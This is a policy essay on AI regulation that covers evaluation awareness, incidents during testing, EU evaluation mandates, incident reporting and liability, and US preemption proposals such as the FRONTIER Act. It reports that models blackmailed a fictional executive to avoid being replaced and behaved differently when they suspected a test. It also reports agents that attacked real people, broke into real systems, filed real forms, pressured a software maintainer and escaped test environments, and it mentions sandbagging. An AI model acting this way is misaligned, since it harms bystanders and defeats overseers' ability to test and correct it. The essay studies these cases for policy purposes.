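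Those figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for not reporting how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair, because suspicion can make a model behave better or worse. In the experiments described in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55 per cent of cases where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was in a test, so a tester who never read the model's reasoning would have underestimated the danger.

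Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why Mythos 5 attacked real people during a British government test. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said real people would be harmed. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real, so a failed test is better evidence than a passed one.

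This matters most for behaviour that is rare and severe. Suppose an agent would steal a password in one of every 10,000 real tasks. In 30,000 realistic tests, evaluators would expect to see three thefts, with about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. If the agent recognised 90 per cent of these as tests and behaved well in them, only 3,000 would be informative. Evaluators would then expect 0.3 thefts, with about a 74 per cent chance of seeing none, so they would probably declare a dangerous agent safe.

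Everyday errors are much easier to catch. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2 per cent of its answers about medicines, 1,000 test questions should produce about 20 errors. Even if the chatbot made half as many errors in tests as in normal use, evaluators would still see about ten. They could also compare the test results with a sample of real conversations, which would contain plenty of errors, whereas the password theft might leave no trace until the damage was done.

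Developers can respond by making tests more realistic or by watching models in other ways. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and has other AI agents search for misbehaviour. These methods help, but they also depend on people or other models being able to follow what a model is doing, and UK AISI says that ability is weakening. Suspicion matters less for tests of capability, because a model that writes a working cyberattack has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. However, a model could hide a skill by doing badly on purpose.

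### When a test does harm

Tests can also hurt people who aren't part of them. Anthropic's models filed 20 visa applications with the State Department during tests, one in May 2026 and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). The practice websites the models were supposed to use had failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026).

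Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action. It does not name the organisations affected, and the company said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. The report includes the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

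Tests of dangerous skills can go more seriously wrong. The Hugging Face breach began as a test, and so did the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the three by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the models connected to the internet. The models broke into about one organisation for every 47,000 runs. If a mandate doubled the number of runs and containment stayed the same, we would expect about twice as many victims.

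Government testers have had the same problem. During the British test in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute found that no real-world harm resulted. Moving tests from companies to a public body would not remove this risk.

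After the visa applications, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects outsiders but makes tests less realistic. A model that finds broken links and invented companies has more reason to suspect a test, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. Detailed copies of real websites would reduce both the risk to outsiders and the loss of realism, but they would be expensive. Mandates that require developers to run tests should also require them to contain those tests.

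### Scoring evaluation mandates

Testing a model's safeguards helps reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, because weak safeguards are a cause of fraud and self-harm as well as weapons misuse. Biased hiring and loss of control over AI have little in common, so they need different tests.

The EU's evaluation mandate applies only to the largest models. Developers must always evaluate these models for risks involving weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, but they must evaluate sexual deepfakes and discrimination only if they judge those risks to be systemic.

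Nobody has shown that the duty to evaluate models has reduced harm. The AI Office has asked questions and threatened recalls. The evidence from Reuel and colleagues predates the office's enforcement powers. Developers do fix some problems they find in tests, but they already did so before the law required testing.

The co-harms fall mostly on bystanders, such as the owners of systems attacked by escaped models. Passing a test can also give false assurance about rare and severe behaviour. The cost to small developers is low because the threshold exempts most of them.

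For several present harms, dedicated rules work better than evaluation mandates. An EU ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, as 高 describes. It applies to models of any size and doesn't depend on a developer's view of which risks are systemic. The postponed rules for high-risk systems should likewise do more for job applicants. For catastrophic risk, evaluation has no good substitute, since a regulator can't wait for a disaster to learn what a model can do.

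The EU's evaluation duty scores +1 each for present harm and catastrophic risk. The present-harm score is weak and is based on the tests for cyberattacks and manipulation. The catastrophic-risk score depends more on tests of capability than of behaviour, and it would rise to +2 if the AI Office used a bad result to keep a dangerous model off the market.

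## How the measures help or hinder one another

Climate researchers judge packages of policies as well as single ones, because one policy can cancel the effect of another. Suppose a government caps power companies' emissions at 100 million tonnes a year and lets them trade permits. It then subsidises wind farms, which replace coal plants that emitted 10 million tonnes a year. The owners of those plants sell their spare permits to other companies, which emit the 10 million tonnes instead. Total emissions stay at 100 million tonnes unless the government also lowers the cap.

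Other combinations work better than single policies. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (2024), Annika Stechemesser and colleagues examined 1,500 policies that 41 countries had adopted since 1998. They found only 63 cases in which emissions fell sharply, and most of these followed a mix of policies. AI measures can also cancel or strengthen one another, and the most likely conflict is between incident reporting and liability.

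### Reports that become evidence

Suppose a family is suing a chatbot company for $100 million, and the company discovers that its safeguards fail in long conversations. If it keeps quiet, the family has a 10 per cent chance of winning. If it files a frank report that the family's lawyers can obtain, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Reporting therefore raises the company's expected damages from $10 million to $40 million. Even if the law required a report, California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too small to change the company's decision.

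A safe harbour legally protects people or companies that report promptly and candidly. In American aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule by mistake can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the report and sends the pilot proof of filing. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

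*Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, credits this arrangement with helping to make flying so safe, though better aircraft and training surely helped too. The arrangement protects the pilot only from the regulator, and an injured passenger can still sue the airline.

GovAI recommends a trial of safe harbours for AI companies. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they report in good faith. How much victims would lose depends on what the safe harbour protects.

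| What the law protects | What the company gains | What a victim loses |
|---|---|---|
| The company from a regulator's fine, as in aviation | A small saving | No right to compensation or evidence |
| The report from use in court, but not the underlying logs and emails | Less risk in writing frankly | A ready-made account of what went wrong |
| The company from damages for the harm it reports | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars | Compensation |

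In the example, waiving the fine would not reduce the extra $30 million in expected damages, so the company would still keep quiet. Protecting the report would remove much of that cost, and the family could still demand the logs. American federal courts have a similar rule, under which a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Without it, companies might delay repairs. Protecting the company from damages would go much too far, since it could harm someone and owe nothing as long as it filed a report.

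Near misses are the best place to start a trial, because there is usually nobody to compensate. The protection should end if the company doesn't fix the fault, since a later victim would need the report to prove that the company knew. Regulators could then compare how quickly companies report protected and unprotected kinds of incident, and how often outsiders discover unreported incidents of each kind. But there are so few frontier developers that even a successful trial would produce fairly weak evidence.

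### From a test result to a standard of care

Reports, audits and evaluations can also supply the proof that plaintiffs lack. Suppose a law requires a chatbot developer to simulate 1,000 long conversations with users in distress, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in 20 of them, or 2 per cent. The developer could add a safeguard that lowers the rate to 0.2 per cent for $3 million a year, but its managers decline. A user later dies after a long conversation, and the family sues for negligence.

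The test result shows that the developer knew about the danger. An audit can establish when managers saw the result and who rejected the safeguard. If a rival had reported the same fault and described how it fixed it, the family could show that the safeguard was feasible. They would then have most of what they need for Learned Hand's test, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent:

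1. Suppose 100,000 distressed users have long conversations with the chatbot each year. At 2 per cent, 2,000 of them get a harmful reply.
2. The safeguard would prevent 90 per cent of these replies, or 1,800.
3. If one harmful reply in 500 leads to a death, it would prevent 3.6 deaths a year.
4. At $10 million per death, the expected harm prevented is $36 million, which is 12 times the safeguard's cost.

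The least certain number is one in 500, because a simulated conversation can't show how often a harmful reply leads to a death. But the safeguard would be worth its cost if the rate were above one in 6,000, so a jury could find the developer careless without knowing the exact rate. The family would still have to prove that the chatbot contributed to this death.

A verdict would not bind other developers, but their lawyers would probably advise them to run the same test and adopt the same safeguard. Once most had done so, a company without the safeguard would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care. Courts could develop a standard for containing AI agents in a similar way, starting from tests that measure how often agents escape.

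Liability and evaluation mandates each make up for a weakness in the other. Liability alone can discourage testing, because a company with no bad results on file is harder to sue. A mandate requires the company to test anyway. The mandate has more force if a developer that ignores a bad result may have to pay damages as well as a modest fine. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) considered liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, the necessary backstop for a proposed federal framework.

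Proof of compliance can also protect a careless company from liability. In most American states, compliance with a safety rule counts in the defendant's favour but does not decide the case. If the required test is too easy, a company could pass it, show the result to the jury and avoid paying damages for harm from a danger it knew the test had missed.

### What Congress might trade away

Since 2025 the technology industry and President Trump have pressed Congress to preempt, or override, state AI laws. The early proposals would have removed many protections against present harm and offered little in return. Later ones also included duties for frontier developers.

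In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI rules, which would probably have suspended New York City's hiring audits. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July, after what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as weeks of intense debate. Supporters next tried to put an override of state rules in the annual defence bill, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

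Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court and draft a federal law overriding them. DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* explains that the draft was to exempt state rules on child safety, data centres and state government purchasing. The order did not repeal any state law, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

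The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 posed a greater threat to people already harmed. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Depending on its wording, a federal law that did so could have ended the families' suits against OpenAI. But Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework did not change the law by itself.

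In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says development covered anything a developer did before deploying a model, so a state could have lost the power to require bias tests during training. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected immediately, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

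Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

| Proposal | State laws at risk | Federal duties offered |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, 2025 | Most state and local AI rules | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Many AI rules, including those on developers' liability | No new federal rulemaking agency |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Transparency, incident reports and outside audits |
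| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Stronger versions of these duties, and emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | A duty of care, and power to block unsafe models |

The Senate draft comes from Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### What the FRONTIER Act offers

The FRONTIER Act would remove little existing protection against present harm, because the state laws it targets provide little. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists what states could keep, including general laws, protections for minors and rules on how businesses use AI. California's suit over the Hugging Face breach rests on general laws, so it could probably continue.

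The larger loss would be future state laws. The bill would prohibit states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California could therefore struggle to carry out its own recommendation to expand incident reporting, or to make developers report chatbot-related deaths of adults.

For catastrophic risk, the bill is stronger than the state laws in several ways.

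| | State frontier laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control without an injury | Usually not reportable | Reportable within 72 hours |
| What outside auditors judge | In Illinois, mainly whether a developer kept its promises | For the largest developers, also whether safeguards are adequate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation in California | Usually $1 million per violation per day |
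| Power to suspend a dangerous model | None | Yes, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, in California | None |

The reporting rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobedience. No state frontier law gives officials a comparable power. But the bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could use optimistic forecasts to justify a very large risk.

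Auditors would also have less reason to be careful. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar lawsuits against a licensed auditor over a catastrophe from a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The immunity would help attract auditors, since few firms would accept the work if one mistake could cost them billions. But auditors would already have a reason to be lenient, because the developers would still hire them.

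*Congress moves at tech pace* identifies two further weaknesses. Officials would have no power to demand documents when investigating an incident, and they could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training brought dangerous models below the threshold, states could not fill the gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticises the lack of a route for whistleblowers.

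### The case for and against a single standard

Supporters of a federal override argue that companies cannot easily follow 50 sets of rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said, for example, that some state laws require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. Schruers said inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most and could drive some out of certain states. His association estimated that a ten-year pause on state rules would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025), but part of that figure depends on tax revenue from a productivity boom that may not happen.

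Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test ideas for federal lawmakers to copy. He would leave deepfakes, fraud and children's safety to the states and have the federal government handle catastrophic risks. He objected to a proposed three-year override, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law.

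Schruers's examples give little support to the FRONTIER Act. The Act would leave age-verification laws in place, and the state frontier laws it would override already spare most small businesses. A better justification is that it would impose stronger duties on the largest developers nationwide. Congress could do the same with Butler's approach, in which federal law sets a minimum and states may go further. Developers would face some extra paperwork, but a weak or unenforced federal law would do less damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that the bill's ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down its transparency duties.

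None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will control both chambers from January. Democrats could demand stronger protections in exchange for an override, but Trump could veto the resulting bill.

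### One staff for two kinds of risk

Measures that complement each other in principle may still compete for the same staff. The EU's AI Office supervises developers' work on both kinds of risk, such as election manipulation and loss of control. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, roughly one for each company that received the first requests for information.

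If four people needed six months to test a model thoroughly for one risk, the unit could complete 18 such tests a year. That would cover 4.5 models if it tested each for weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, or 3.6 if it also tested for discrimination. The extra test might well be worthwhile, but the unit would test about a fifth fewer models for catastrophic risk unless the office hired more people.

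The American proposals have the same problem. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* found that the FRONTIER Act provided no money for the official who would run its programme, though the bill does charge large developers for the cost of registering them. In the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed, developers could release a model if the federal testers missed their deadline, so an understaffed agency could let models through before it had finished testing them.

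Tinbergen's rule, that two independent targets need at least two instruments, suggests giving present harms and catastrophic risk separate budgets. Specialists in the two areas could still share an incident database and a system for licensing auditors. Under a single budget, a frightening incident may pull staff away from discrimination cases for months, or a wave of complaints about chatbots may leave nobody to study an escaped AI agent.

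### Whether a second benefit wins support

Supporters of shared measures hope that a law with two benefits will attract two groups of voters. Climate researchers have tested this idea, with mixed results. *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers* (Bain et al., 2012) describes an experiment with 347 participants that focused on people who deny that humans are changing the climate. Some read that climate action would make society more caring or advance the economy and technology, while others read about avoiding climate risks. The first group had stronger intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways.

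Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found no such advantage in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016). In two survey experiments with 1,675 participants in total, they compared the usual argument about climate risk with arguments about innovation and jobs, stronger communities, and health. Changing the argument did not reliably increase support for climate policy.

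The studies may disagree because they examined different things. Bain and colleagues focused on people who rejected the main reason for acting, and measured what those people intended to do themselves. Bernauer and McGrath measured support for government policy. Their study is the closer comparison for AI laws, because a legislator needs votes for a bill more than changes in personal behaviour. Bain and colleagues' results suggest that a present-harm argument might still help with people who dismiss talk of catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments do not settle this, since they measured concern about AI and not support for particular laws.

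Incidents may persuade legislators more than a measure's second benefit does. When Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, she cited a model that had escaped its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Promising too much is also risky, because legislators who believe that a frontier AI law protects job applicants may see less need for a law that does.

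### Making society harder to damage

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that governments should put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They call it the most neglected part of the response to AI and say it "must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when a developer's safeguards fail or a criminal uses an open-weight model. A related essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues for resilience over drastic steps such as restricting what companies may release.

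Suppose criminals use AI in 1,000 attacks on hospitals each year, and 200 of those rely on one company's closed model. If better safeguards on that model stop half of the 200, they prevent 100 attacks. If better hospital security stops half of all 1,000, it prevents 500, whichever models the criminals use. Better security would protect patients now and also make a catastrophic attack harder. The British finding that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the recent AI-assisted attacks supports this argument.

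Resilience can't replace the other measures. A backup system doesn't help an applicant rejected by biased software, and no society can recover from a permanent loss of human control. Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to limit how fast AI changes society, which would give hospitals and governments time to prepare. If Kokotajlo's faster forecast is right, they may not have enough time. Hospitals also need to know what to defend against, which they can learn from incident reports and evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues propose a portfolio of defences, so their argument is mainly about where to spend additional money. Better security is probably the best use of that money against attacks that use models anyone can download. If a dangerous model is still inside its developer's data centre, governments have more to gain from inspecting the developer and being able to stop it.
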